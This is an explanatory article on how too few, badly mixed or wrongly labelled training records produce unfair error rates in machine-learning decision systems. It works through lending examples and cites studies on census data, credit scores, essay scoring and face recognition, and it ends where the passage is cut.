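# Bias from limited and unrepresentative training data in machine-learning decision systems

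## How a decision system learns from past records

Machine-learning software finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use it to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, release on bail or extra medical care. A system that works worse, or decides more harshly, for some groups of people than for others is usually said to have algorithmic bias. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines this bias as "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate performance or outcomes" based on race, gender or another attribute. Much of it comes from the records of past cases, which may include too few people from some group, the wrong mix of people, or incorrectly recorded outcomes.

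Lending illustrates the steps. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes credit scoring as a statistical technology that puts a number on the risk a borrower poses, which lenders use to judge applications, find customers and manage existing accounts. A hypothetical lender has files on 10,000 past borrowers, 9,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. These could be two ethnic groups, or natives and immigrants. In group A, 20% of borrowers defaulted, meaning they failed to repay as agreed. In group B, 30% did. These percentages are the groups' base rates. A base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome the system predicts, which here is default.

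### From a loan file to a decision

Each file holds features and a label. The features are facts the lender had when it made the loan, such as income, existing debts, recent late payments and length of credit history. The label is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if they repaid. The 10,000 files are the training data.

Even a label as plain as "defaulted" involves a choice. The textbook chapter *Classification* analyses US credit data from 2003 in which a borrower counts as a bad case after falling 90 days behind on any account, or after acquiring a new collection-agency account or public record item. A lender that waited 180 days would label some of the same people differently.

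Training is a search for a formula that turns features into a score between 0 and 1. The training program starts with some set of weights for the features, computes a score for every past borrower, measures how far each score lies from the label, and averages the misses. Then it adjusts the weights to lower the average, and repeats this until the average stops falling. A common choice is to square the misses:

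average error = (1/n) × Σ (rᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here rᵢ is the score of borrower i, yᵢ is that borrower's label, and n is 10,000. Suppose that 100 borrowers have identical features and that 30 of them defaulted. The formula must give all 100 the same score. A score of 0.5 produces an average squared error of 0.25, a score of 0.2 produces 0.22, and a score of 0.3 produces 0.21, which is the minimum. So the search pushes the score towards the frequency of default among people with those features, which is why a lender can read 0.3 as a 30% risk.

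Few real borrowers have identical files, though. Ten features with five possible values each make almost ten million combinations, and the lender has records for only 10,000 people. For most combinations, the system has to base the score on similar borrowers, and patterns shared by many borrowers affect it more than patterns shared by few. The average counts every borrower once, so group A gets nine-tenths of the weight. The procedure does not check how the remaining error is divided between the groups.

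Leaving group membership out of the features may have little effect, because many ordinary facts correlate weakly with membership and together can identify it. *Classification* gives the example of Pinterest, a website that women in the United States were slightly more likely to visit. One visit reveals little about a person's sex, but a full browsing history can reveal it. Features that reveal group membership in this way are called proxies. If membership helps to predict default, a system trained without it tends to rely more on proxies.

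Suppose the formula gives a new applicant a score of 30%. The lender needs a threshold, the score above which it refuses a loan, and the right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If a default loses the lender three times what a repaid loan earns, a loan with default risk p brings in, on average, (1 − p) − 3p, which is above zero only when p is below 25%. With its threshold at 25%, the lender refuses her, although seven in ten people with her score would have repaid. The worked example in *Classification* assumes a loss six times the gain, which puts the threshold at one-seventh, or about 14%. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold would be 50%.

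### Counting the mistakes

The system flags everyone whose score lies above the threshold, and the lender refuses the people it flags. To find out how good the flags are, the lender needs cases whose outcome it already knows, preferably ones it kept out of training, because a formula can fit accidents of the files that produced it. Suppose the check gives these figures for group A, scaled to all 9,000 borrowers:

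| Group A | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,080 | 720 | 1,800 |
| Not flagged | 720 | 6,480 | 7,200 |
| Total | 1,800 | 7,200 | 9,000 |

The system is right about 7,560 of the 9,000, or 84%. That is less impressive than it sounds, since a rule that flagged nobody would be right about 80%. The more useful rates divide one cell of the table by the total of a row or column, and it matters which total:

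- The true positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the system flags: 1,080 of 1,800, or 60%. The other 40% is the false negative rate.
- The false positive rate is the share of repayers whom the system flags: 720 of 7,200, or 10%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who defaulted: 1,080 of 1,800, or 60%.

The true positive rate and the positive predictive value are the same here only because the number of people flagged happens to equal the number of defaulters.

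"Positive" means that the predicted event occurs, whether or not it is welcome. For this lender the event is default, so a false positive is a person who would have repaid but gets no loan. In the credit example in *Classification*, the positive outcome is repayment, so a false positive is a person who gets a loan and defaults. Anyone comparing two studies has to check which convention each one follows.

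Calibration is a property of the scores before any threshold is applied. Scores are calibrated if about 30% of the people given a score of 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. A comparison of groups requires calibration within each group. In group A, where 60% of the flagged people and 10% of the rest defaulted, calibrated scores would average 60% among the flagged and 10% among the rest.

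If the features reveal who belongs to which group, ordinary training often comes close to calibration in every group, for the reason the 100 identical borrowers illustrate. *Classification* includes a test on US census records from California, Texas and Florida, in which a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, learned to predict income. It was nearly calibrated for each of the three largest racial groups, and for men and women. Calibration describes everyone with a given score collectively, so an applicant at 30% may be one of the three in ten who default or one of the seven who repay. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) notes that applying a single threshold to calibrated scores generally leaves groups with unequal positive predictive values.

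A third kind of comparison does not use outcomes. A system has equal selection rates if it flags, or equivalently approves, the same share of every group. This lender flags 20% of group A, so it would have to flag 200 of the 1,000 people in group B, where 300 defaulted. A careless decision-maker can easily meet this standard. *Classification* describes a company that hires the same share of two groups but chooses diligently in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen recruits perform worse, so the company's records make their group look worse. People have defended equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration as measures of fairness, but the three generally cannot all hold at once when base rates differ.

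### What makes a sample representative

These figures all depend on whose files the lender has, and the standard advice is to use a representative sample. Statisticians have disagreed about the word "representative" for more than a century. Anders Kiaer, the director of Norway's statistical office, proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, calling his aim an "approximate miniature" of the population. As Chasalow and Levy (2021) recount in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, some of his colleagues thought the idea dangerous, and later writers used "representative" to mean anything from a proportionate match to general inclusiveness.

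Suppose a lender can check only 2,000 of its files by hand and plans to open branches in a region where 40% of applicants belong to group B. Three meanings of "representative" would lead it to choose different samples.

- To mirror its past borrowers, it takes 1,800 files from group A and 200 from group B. Only about 60 of the 200 will be defaulters.
- To cover both groups well enough to predict for each, it might take 1,000 from each, which gives it 300 defaulters from group B but matches no actual population.
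- To match the people it is about to judge, it takes 1,200 from group A and 800 from group B.

*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) compares mirroring with coverage in models that predict Californians' incomes from census data. One model learned from a sample of about 31,000 people that mirrored the state's mix of age, sex and race, and the other from an equally large sample that deliberately favoured unusual people. Overall error was 5% higher with the coverage sample than with the mirroring sample, at 0.83 against 0.79 on a squared-error scale. But the measured disparity in predicted incomes between White people (62% of the data) and Native Americans (0.9%) was a third smaller, at 0.16 against 0.24. The coverage sample also reduced the disparity that remained after accounting for actual income. Neither disparity directly measures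 accuracy for Native Americans, so the results do not show that predictions for them improved.

A skin-lesion classifier trained on images that roughly mirrored the source population was still less reliable on darker skin when it flagged a lesion as malignant. The images came from HAM10000, a widely used collection of 10,015 images from Austria and Australia, which has about 20 images of lighter skin for each one of darker skin. Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Representativity*, put the ratio in the source population at about 22 to 1. They trained standard image classifiers on HAM10000 and tested them on 165 images from Bogotá, 58 of them from people with darker skin. When one of the classifiers flagged a lesion as malignant, it was right 90% of the time on lighter skin and 48% on darker skin. The test set is small, and this measure, called positive predictive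 value, also drops where the disease is rarer, so the training images may not account for the whole gap. The same classifier caught 89% of malignant lesions on lighter skin and 79% on darker skin, a smaller gap that could have been chance.

To represent the people a system will judge, training data must also reflect the period they live in. In the 1880s, American life insurers charged Black customers the standard price for two-thirds of the standard benefit, citing mortality figures from the 1870 census and other sources. Campaigners argued that figures shaped by slavery could not represent the lives of free people, and from 1884 they won laws against the practice in several Northern states. Chasalow and Levy use the episode to distinguish the objection that the old data no longer described the present from the objection that equal treatment was a right whatever the data showed.

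Official texts do not always make clear what they mean by "representative". The Federal Reserve built the model for its 2007 study from the credit records of "a nationally representative sample of individuals". Such a sample suits a question about the whole country but may not represent a single lender's customers well. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act calls for data that is "sufficiently representative" with regard to the persons or groups on whom the system will be used. This is closest to the third of the lender's samples, though "sufficiently" could also be read to include coverage.

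### Three faults in the records

The lender's files can fail in three separate ways:

- Too few cases: if only a dozen borrowers in group B are self-employed, chance largely decides what score self-employed people in group B receive.
- The wrong mix of cases: if group B makes up 10% of the files and 40% of future applicants, training weighs the two groups' errors in proportions that no longer apply.
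- Wrong labels: if staff allowed group A borrowers a few extra weeks before recording a default, and allowed group B borrowers none, the files exaggerate the difference between the groups.

A set of files can have one of these faults without the others. Suresh and Guttag (2019) point out in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that a group forming 5% of a population is likely to get a less reliable model even from perfect sampling, because the data contain too few cases from that group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* likewise distinguishes the requirement that data match the population from the requirement that they contain enough examples of everyone. A lender with ten million files could have the opposite problem, with plenty of group B borrowers but in the wrong proportion.

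Collecting more data can correct the underrepresentation of a group but not bias in the labels. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She adds pictures of women until the data include equal numbers of women and men, and the detector improves. A colleague whose system rates few women as suitable for a job also collects many more records of women, but this changes nothing. His labels are human assessors' ratings, used as a proxy for the candidates' actual ability, and more ratings from the same assessors have the same bias.

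"Bias" has a narrower meaning in statistics, where an estimate is biased if it misses the true value in a consistent direction. A lending system that predicted a 35% chance of default for borrowers of whom 30% default would be biased in this sense, even if it made the same error for every group. Unfairness is a moral or legal judgement, and a system can treat people unfairly even when its estimates are accurate. A 30% default rate recorded for one group might be correct and still result from low wages caused by earlier discrimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this as accurate data about an unjust world. Collecting more records will not settle what a lender owes such borrowers.

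Everything so far assumes a model trained on the lender's own files. A lender could instead use a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its developers first train it to predict how text continues, using very large amounts of general text, and then shape how it answers in a stage called post-training. The lender can describe an applicant to it in words and ask whether she will repay. Most of the model's relevant knowledge comes from the general text. The records of the 10,000 borrowers do not affect its answer unless the lender includes some of them in its request or trains the model further on them. How well such a model judges a record has to be tested by experiment. The same three faults can occur in its training text, but the lender has no column of labels to check and no count of how many people from group B the text describes.

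## What too few examples do to predictions about a group

A perfectly proportional sample still contains fewer people from a small group than from a large one, and averages over few people vary more by chance. Suppose the lender's 10,000 files are a random draw from all the people it might have lent to, and staff recorded every default correctly. The default rates in the files will still miss the true rates by some amount. The standard error measures the typical size of the miss:

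standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the true default rate and n is the number of borrowers. About 95% of random samples give a rate within 1.96 standard errors of p.

| Borrowers | Number | True default rate | Standard error | Range of 95% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,000 | 20% | 0.4 points | 19% to 21% |
| Group B | 1,000 | 30% | 1.4 points | 27% to 33% |
| Self-employed people in group B | 50 | 30% | 6.5 points | 17% to 43% |

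The standard error of a group's estimated default rate shrinks with the square root of the number of borrowers, so halving it takes four times as many borrowers. Enlarging every group by the same factor makes each estimate more precise but doesn't change the ratio between the groups' standard errors. If two groups have equal default rates and one has one-ninth as many borrowers, its standard error is three times as large, whether the lender has ten thousand borrowers in total or ten million.

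The misses matter most for people near the lender's threshold of a 25% risk of default. Suppose homeowners in both groups default at a true rate of 20%, so the lender should lend to all of them. The lender relies on the rates recorded in its files, which include 450 homeowners from group A and 50 from group B. The recorded rate for group A's homeowners will exceed 25% by chance in about one sample in 250. For group B's homeowners, this happens in about one sample in five, and the lender then refuses people who are as safe as group A's homeowners.

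O'Neill and Costello (2023), in *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning*, point out that even in a large dataset, such as a lender's millions of files, the sets of similar people on which a model bases its predictions are mostly small. They also argue that small sets push predictions toward one-half. If every possible rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the best estimate after seeing an outcome K times among N people is (K + 1)/(N + 2), which is closer to one-half than the recorded rate, K/N. For example, if all 16 similar people in a majority group had high incomes, the estimate for the next such person is 94%, compared with 83% if all four similar people in a minority group did.

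O'Neill and Costello looked for this pattern in Adult, a widely used set of US census records for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. A decision tree predicted high incomes less often than they occurred, by 25% among women and 17% among men. Across more than 70 subsets of Adult and of a criminal-justice dataset, their measure of the small-sample effect correlated with the actual shortfall (0.56 and 0.85 for the two datasets). These results fit the theory but don't establish it, because a standard decision tree uses the recorded rate in each set of similar people and does not apply their formula. A 50% threshold also tends to produce too few predictions of a rare outcome, and high incomes were rarer among the women.

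### Noise, bias and variance

Having few examples is only one reason a model might do badly on a group. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's average error into three parts. As a thought experiment, suppose the lender could draw its files many times and train a new model on each draw.

- Noise is the error that would remain with the best possible score for each combination of features. Borrowers with identical files do not all behave alike.
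- Bias, in the statistical sense, is the error that arises because the average score over all the draws differs from the best possible score.
- Variance is the error that arises because the score from any one draw differs from that average.

The gap between two groups then divides in the same way:

gap = |(noise_A − noise_B) + (bias_A − bias_B) + (variance_A − variance_B)|

Expected squared error is the sum of noise, bias and variance. For false positive and false negative rates, Chen and colleagues weight the noise and the variance, and a weight can be negative. Variance can reduce error when the average model is wrong about someone, because an unstable model will sometimes be right by chance.

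To see how the parts trade off, suppose 450 of the self-employed borrowers are in group A, with a true default rate of 20%, and 50 are in group B, with a true rate of 30%. The lender can score each group by its own recorded rate, or pool all 500 and give everyone the same score, which will average 21%.

| Self-employed borrowers | Noise | Bias | Variance | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
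| Group A, own rate | 0.1600 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.1604 |
| Group A, pooled rate | 0.1600 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.1604 |
| Group B, own rate | 0.2100 | 0 | 0.0042 | 0.2142 |
| Group B, pooled rate | 0.2100 | 0.0081 | 0.0003 | 0.2184 |

Pooling makes no difference to group A. For group B, it removes nearly all the error from variance but adds more error from bias, because the score now mostly describes group A. If group B had only 20 self-employed borrowers, pooling would be better, because a rate based on 20 people is so unreliable. A small group therefore tends to get either an unstable score of its own or a stable score that mostly describes a larger group.

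More files would shrink the variance, but not the bias of a formula too simple to treat the groups differently. Reducing that bias takes a more flexible model. Neither step reduces the noise, which makes up most of the error in the table and most of the gap between the groups. Better features can reduce it. If the lender knew how steady each person's income was, it could separate some of the likely defaulters from the rest. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) gives the traditional description of noise as irreducible error, which is correct as long as the features stay fixed. Any noise left after the lender has measured everything it can will remain, however many files it collects.

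In practice nobody knows the best possible score, so it is hard to tell noise from bias. Chen and colleagues work around this by training on larger and larger samples and fitting a curve to each group's error:

error = αn^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as the number of cases n grows. The second, δ, is an estimate of what would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. The method gave a different result on each of three tasks.

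The first task was to predict high income in the Adult dataset, so a false negative is a high earner classified as a low earner. The gap between women's and men's false negative rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The fitted curves suggested that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. Among executives and managers, the false negative rate was 41% for women and 16% for men, which suggested that the data lacked useful features. Job titles more specific than "manager" might help.

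The second task was to predict deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients at a Boston hospital. Group size was a poor guide to accuracy. Hispanic patients, who made up about 3% of the data, had a lower error rate than any other group, including white patients, who made up 71%. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and the curves suggested that more notes would not help. Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

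The third task was to predict the star ratings of book reviews from their text. Reviews of books by women made up 18% of the data, and the squared error was 0.36 for those reviews and 0.22 for reviews of books by men. The estimated δ was almost the same for both groups, and adding reviews of women's books removed the gap in error. These extrapolations deserve some caution because a test on artificial data in the same paper showed that δ is hard to estimate from samples of ordinary size.

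### Smaller samples, smaller gaps

The income and book-review results suggest that gaps shrink as data accumulate. Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, found conditions under which they grow. They define two quantities, using "discrimination" to mean the difference between two groups on some measure such as the false positive rate:

- Sample size bias is the discrimination of models trained on m cases, minus the discrimination that models would show with unlimited cases. The groups keep their population proportions throughout.
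- Underrepresentation bias is the discrimination of models trained on a given mix of groups, minus the discrimination of models trained on the same number of cases in the population's proportions.

Either quantity can be negative, which means the limited data produced a smaller gap. In practice, Zhioua and colleagues used the largest training set they had in place of unlimited data.

The researchers used the Adult, Dutch census and COMPAS datasets. COMPAS contains records of American defendants and is used to predict reoffending. For each sample size, they drew 30 samples, trained a model on each and averaged the gaps. To study the mix of groups, they kept the total at 1,000 cases and varied one group's share from under 1% to over 99%. An earlier version of the work, Zhioua and Binkytė (2023), *Shedding Light on Underrepresentation and Sampling Bias in Machine Learning*, lists the five kinds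 of model: logistic regression, decision trees, random forests, nearest neighbours and support vector machines.

On the original datasets, both biases were largest for tiny or very lopsided samples and shrank as the samples approached the full population. Gaps in overall error changed less than gaps in false positive or true positive rates. Zhioua and colleagues then altered the data to make the groups very unequal. In one version of Adult, 90% of men and 10% of women had high incomes. Models trained on small samples of this version had smaller gaps than models trained on large ones, by as much as 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the two groups had equal rates of high income, sample size made almost no difference.

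Their explanation is that a model needs enough cases to learn that sex predicts income. Sex contributed little to the predictions when there were few cases, and more as the sample grew. Lopsided samples had a similar effect, since a model trained on hardly any women has little chance to learn how their incomes differ from men's. In data where the groups started out equal, however, extreme underrepresentation created a gap.

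This is compatible with the shrinking gap that Chen and colleagues found in Adult. They used the original data, where the groups differ less, and left sex out of the features. Extra cases reduce the variance that affects small groups most, but they also let the model learn whatever differences between groups the data contain. Which effect is larger depends on the data. A lender that finds a small gap when trying out a system on a few hundred files therefore cannot assume that the gap will be small in the full system. Averaging over 30 models also hides how much individual models can vary. When Zhioua and Binkytė predicted law students' first-year grades from fewer than 20 training cases, the variance was large enough to reverse the measured bias, so that it favoured women.

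Zhioua and colleagues trained models on Dutch census data from 100 men and a growing number of randomly chosen women, from 2 to 100. As they added women, the gap between men and women widened on every measure except one. The gap narrowed when they added only women with the favourable outcome. They conclude that more cases from a biased source can reinforce an unfair link between group and outcome, and they advise balancing outcomes as well as groups.

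The warning is sound where the labels are wrong, because more files from the same source repeat the same errors. But the advice goes further than the experiment supports. The training sets never exceeded 200 people, and a benchmark dataset cannot be used to determine how much of the difference between men and women reflects error or injustice in the records. Adding only favourable cases also trains the model on a rate of favourable outcomes that differs from the population's, so its scores may stop matching real frequencies.

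### Thin files

A lender can also have data on plenty of people from a group but too little information about each one. Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied this problem in American mortgage lending in *How Costly is Noise?*, using credit records for 50 million consumers. They measured how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted whether mortgage applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on some other loan within two years. Using other loans let them include people whose mortgage applications had failed.

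Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who defaults has a worse score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Applicants | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ethnic or racial minority | 0.805 |
| Other applicants | 0.863 |
| Lowest quarter by income | 0.787 |
| Higher income | 0.868 |

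Blattner and Nelson tested whether a shortage of minority applicants in the training data was responsible by building their own models from 364,979 applicants, 23% of them from minorities. Their best model had an AUC gap of 0.047 between minority and other applicants. The gap was 0.048 when they trained a separate model for each group and 0.046 when they weighted the groups equally, so variance and an ill-fitting formula were not the problem at this scale.

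By a rough calculation, differences in credit files accounted for about half of the gap in the credit score's accuracy between disadvantaged groups and other applicants. A "thin" file, which covers few accounts or few years, gives a model little information. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. The score was also less accurate for people who had already defaulted once and for people who had never had a mortgage, and both were more common in the disadvantaged groups. Blattner and Nelson suggest that the rest of the gap may come from defaults that never reach the credit bureaus and from less stable incomes. Adding records of payday loans to their models did not narrow the gap.

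Inaccurate scores can lower a group's approval rate even when they don't overstate the group's risk on average. In the extreme case, a lender knows only which group an applicant belongs to. If it approves applicants whose risk of default is below 25%, it approves everyone in group A, where the risk is 20%, and refuses everyone in group B, where it is 30%. If it could foresee every default, it would approve 80% of group A and 70% of group B. Better information shrinks the gap in approvals from 100 points to 10 without any change in how people repay. Real lenders are somewhere in between. The less a score reveals about an individual, the more a rational lender relies on the average for similar people, and the harder it is for a safe borrower in a risky group to be identified as safe.

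Blattner and Nelson estimated the size of this effect with a model of a competitive mortgage market. In the model, giving minority applicants scores as accurate as everyone else's raised their approval rate from 37.4% to 45.4% and cut the gap with other applicants from 17.1 percentage points to 9.1. For low-income applicants the gap barely changed, from 17.8 points to 17.0, although they write in the abstract that equal accuracy would roughly halve disparities for "disadvantaged groups". The low-income estimate is also based on weaker data. Both estimates assume that lenders know how inaccurate each group's scores are and allow for it, and nobody has tested them by improving the scores.

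People build a credit file by borrowing, so being refused a loan today helps keep a person's file thin. Reporting rent payments, or some other record that people without loans already generate, might add the missing information, which a better algorithm does not supply.

### Measuring a gap in a small group

To check whether its system treats groups equally, a lender has to test it on files kept out of training, and a small group will have few files there too. Suppose the lender sets aside a random fifth of its files, with 1,800 people from group A and 200 from group B. Of these, 1,440 and 140 repaid. The system wrongly flags 144 of group A's repayers, or 10%, and 21 of group B's, or 15%. At these false positive rates, safe borrowers in group B are 1.5 times as likely to be refused as those in group A.

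The standard error of the difference combines the uncertainty in both rates, by a formula that Chen and colleagues set out in an appendix:

√(0.10 × 0.90/1,440 + 0.15 × 0.85/140) = 0.031

The 95% confidence interval is the measured gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is 5 ± 6.1 points, or about −1 to 11. The data are consistent with no gap, and also with a false positive rate in group B about twice group A's. An auditor would be correct to report "no significant difference", but readers could easily take that to mean the system is fair.

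Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 140 people in group B. Even with unlimited group A files, the margin would only fall from 6.1 points to 5.9. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points, the lender would need about 500 repayers from group B. It would have to test on roughly 710 of its 1,000 group B files, leaving about 290 for training.

Large datasets can have the same difficulty, because some error rates are calculated only from people with a particular outcome. The Adult dataset has 32,561 records, but only about a tenth of the women in it have high incomes, so a test set of one-fifth of the records includes roughly 215 high-income women. Chen and colleagues measured false negative rates of 44.8% ± 6.4 points for women and 38.8% ± 2.6 points for men. The gap is therefore 6.0 ± 6.9 points, which could be due to chance.

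Cross-validation is a partial remedy. The lender divides its files into, say, five parts and trains five models, each on four of the parts, then tests each model on the remaining part, so that every file is used once as a test case. With all 700 of group B's repayers in the test, the margin of error falls to about 2.7 points, though this is approximate because the five models share most of their training data. Cross-validation helps much less with smaller subgroups. About 35 of group B's 50 self-employed borrowers repaid, and a false positive rate measured on 35 people has a margin of about 12 points.

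## When a group's share of the training data matters

Group B's 1,000 files are enough to estimate its overall default rate fairly well, but they carry only a tenth of the weight in the average error that training minimises. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, write such an average as a sum over groups:

R(f) = Σ π_g R_g(f)

Here R(f) is the average error of a formula f, R_g(f) is its average error within group g, and π_g is that group's share of the cases. For the lender, the sum is 0.9 × R_A + 0.1 × R_B. If a group makes up 1% of the cases, cutting its average error by 0.1 lowers the total by 0.001, and a rise of about 0.001 in everyone else's average error cancels the gain. At each step of training, the program adjusts the formula in an average of the directions that would reduce each group's error, weighted by the same shares.

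A small weight in the average error does no harm by itself. If the program can reduce group B's error without increasing group A's, doing so lowers the average, however small group B is. The weights matter when a change that reduces one group's error increases the other's.

### When two patterns conflict

Suppose the lender's formula uses a single feature, whether the borrower has a second job, and that half of each group has one. In group A, a second job tends to mean financial strain, so 30% of borrowers with a second job default, compared with 10% of those without. In group B, it tends to mean spare income, so 20% of borrowers with a second job default, compared with 40% of those without. The base rates are still 20% for group A and 30% for group B. The formula can produce only two scores, the average default rate for everyone in the files with a second job and the average for everyone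 without one.

| Group B's share of files | Score with second job | Score without | Avoidable error, group A | Avoidable error, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29.9% | 10.3% | 0.0000 | 0.0490 |
| 10% | 29% | 13% | 0.0005 | 0.0405 |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 90% | 21% | 37% | 0.0405 | 0.0005 |

The avoidable error is the squared error above that of the best possible scores. When group B makes up 10% of the files and the threshold is 25%, the lender refuses everyone who has a second job and lends to everyone else. This is right for group A but backwards for group B, where the lender refuses people with a 20% risk and lends to people with a 40% risk. Adding files from group B only moves the error to group A, because the lender's decisions reverse for both groups once group B makes up more than half of the files.

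The conflict disappears if the feature predicts the same default rate in both groups. Suppose that, in both groups, 40% of people with a second job default and 10% of people without one do. If a third of group A and two-thirds of group B have a second job, the base rates are again 20% and 30%, but now every mix of files produces the same two scores, 40% and 10%.

The effect of a group's share also disappears if the formula is flexible enough to fit both groups' patterns. A formula that includes group membership, or a good proxy for it, can produce four scores instead of two. Group B's scores then depend on group B's own files, so they have the sampling error of any small group.

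### Scoring English learners' answers

Wang and colleagues studied a case where such a conflict is plausible. California's science test asks eighth-grade students for short written answers, which human raters mark 0, 1 or 2. Students who are still learning English write about 14% of the answers. On a typical question, under 4% of these students' answers earn a 2, so their top-scoring answers make up less than 1% of all answers. A learner can show the same knowledge as a fluent student in different wording. If nearly all the 2s in a scoring model's training data come from fluent students, the model may base that score partly on fluent wording.

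The researchers chose five questions with about 200,000 answers each. To imitate a small testing programme, they took BERT, an early language model, and trained it further on roughly 1,400 answers per question to predict the human marks. A sample of that size would include only about 5 to 26 top-scoring answers by learners.

Human raters already gave a 2 to a smaller share of learners than of other students. The model widened that gap on all five questions by an average of 1.2 percentage points, an increase of between 3% and 9% of the original gap. This is bias amplification, in which a model's output shows a stronger link between group and outcome than its training data did.

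Wang and colleagues then used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to generate top-scoring answers in learners' English. It rewrote the scientific content of a fluent student's top answer in the style of a real learner's answer. A second model discarded rewrites that looked artificial. The researchers added 20 of these answers to the training data for each question and compared the result with three other ways of adding 20 top-scoring learner answers. The table shows how much wider the gaps were in the scoring model's marks than in the human marks, averaged over the five questions.

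| Answers added | Extra gap in average mark (scale of 0 to 2) | Extra gap in share given a 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.014 | 1.2 points |
| Copies of answers already in the data | 0.014 | 1.2 points |
| Paraphrases of those answers | 0.017 | 1.3 points |
| New answers by real learners | 0.008 | 0.9 points |
| Generated answers | 0.005 | 0.7 points |

The generated answers removed nearly half of the extra gap in top marks and hardly changed overall accuracy. The extra gap shrank on four of the five questions but grew slightly on the other, from 1.6 points to 1.7. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the apparent advantage over real answers could be due to chance.

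Copying a top-scoring learner's answer gives that group more weight in the average error, just as a new answer would, but adds no information about how learners write. On average, the copies changed nothing. The shortage of varied examples therefore seems to have mattered more than the group's small weight, although five noisy comparisons are not enough to be sure.

### Face recognition

Unequal error rates in face analysis made the composition of training data a public issue. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial programs for classifying faces as male or female made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues recount in *Representation Matters* (2021) that companies responded by collecting more data on the affected groups, which often raised overall accuracy too. But Buolamwini and Gebru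 tested finished products and did not vary the training data, so their results do not show how much of the difference in errors came from that data.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that decide whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 it reported that most of the algorithms it had examined performed differently across demographic groups. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the disparities persist in NIST's latest results.

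A false positive in these tests is a false match, meaning that the program takes two different people for one. A false match can let an impostor through a security check or lead the police to the wrong person. In a talk in June 2026, Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gave these rates for an algorithm from 2023, using the same threshold for everyone:

| People in both photographs | False matches |
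|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | about 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | about 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | about 1 in 72 |

The highest of these rates is more than 200 times the lowest. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists underrepresentation in the training images as one possible cause of such differences. False negatives, where the program fails to match two photos of the same person, depend more on photo quality. For example, poor lighting of dark skin can make them more common.

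Grother also points out that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces. Training on many Chinese faces could explain this, but NIST tests the algorithms without examining how developers trained them. Anatomical similarity also contributes to false matches, and the rates vary with age and sex as well as country. To isolate the effect of a group's share of the training data, researchers have to change that share and hold everything else fixed.

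### Varying the mix

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, ran this experiment on four datasets:

- MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which they coloured red or green. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones.
- MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays. The task was to detect fluid around the lungs.
- HAM10000, the skin-lesion collection. The task was to detect malignant lesions.
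- Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. The task was to detect toxic ones.

They first trained a model on a random part of each dataset. Then they divided the remaining cases into two groups, such as images of men and images of women, and trained the model further on mixes ranging from 0% to 100% of one group in steps of ten points, keeping the total number of cases the same. They repeated each test nine times and fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy against its share of the mix. A slope of 0.10 means that accuracy on a group is about 10 percentage points higher when all the further training cases come from that group than when none do.

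On the three real datasets, the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. The table gives a selection, averaged over the two groups in each comparison.

| Dataset and groups compared | Slope, whole model retrained | Slope, only the last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions: source of the images | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| Comments: sexual orientation mentioned or not | 0.094 | 0.000 |
| Skin lesions: women and men | 0.058 | 0.004 |
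| Comments: race mentioned or not | 0.037 | 0.004 |
| X-rays: front and side views | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| X-rays: under and over 60 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| X-rays: women and men | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| X-rays: white and non-white patients | −0.003 | −0.002 |

The X-ray model was almost equally accurate on women whether its further training included only women or no women. Ceccon and colleagues, whose experiments the next section describes, also found that underrepresentation often made little difference.

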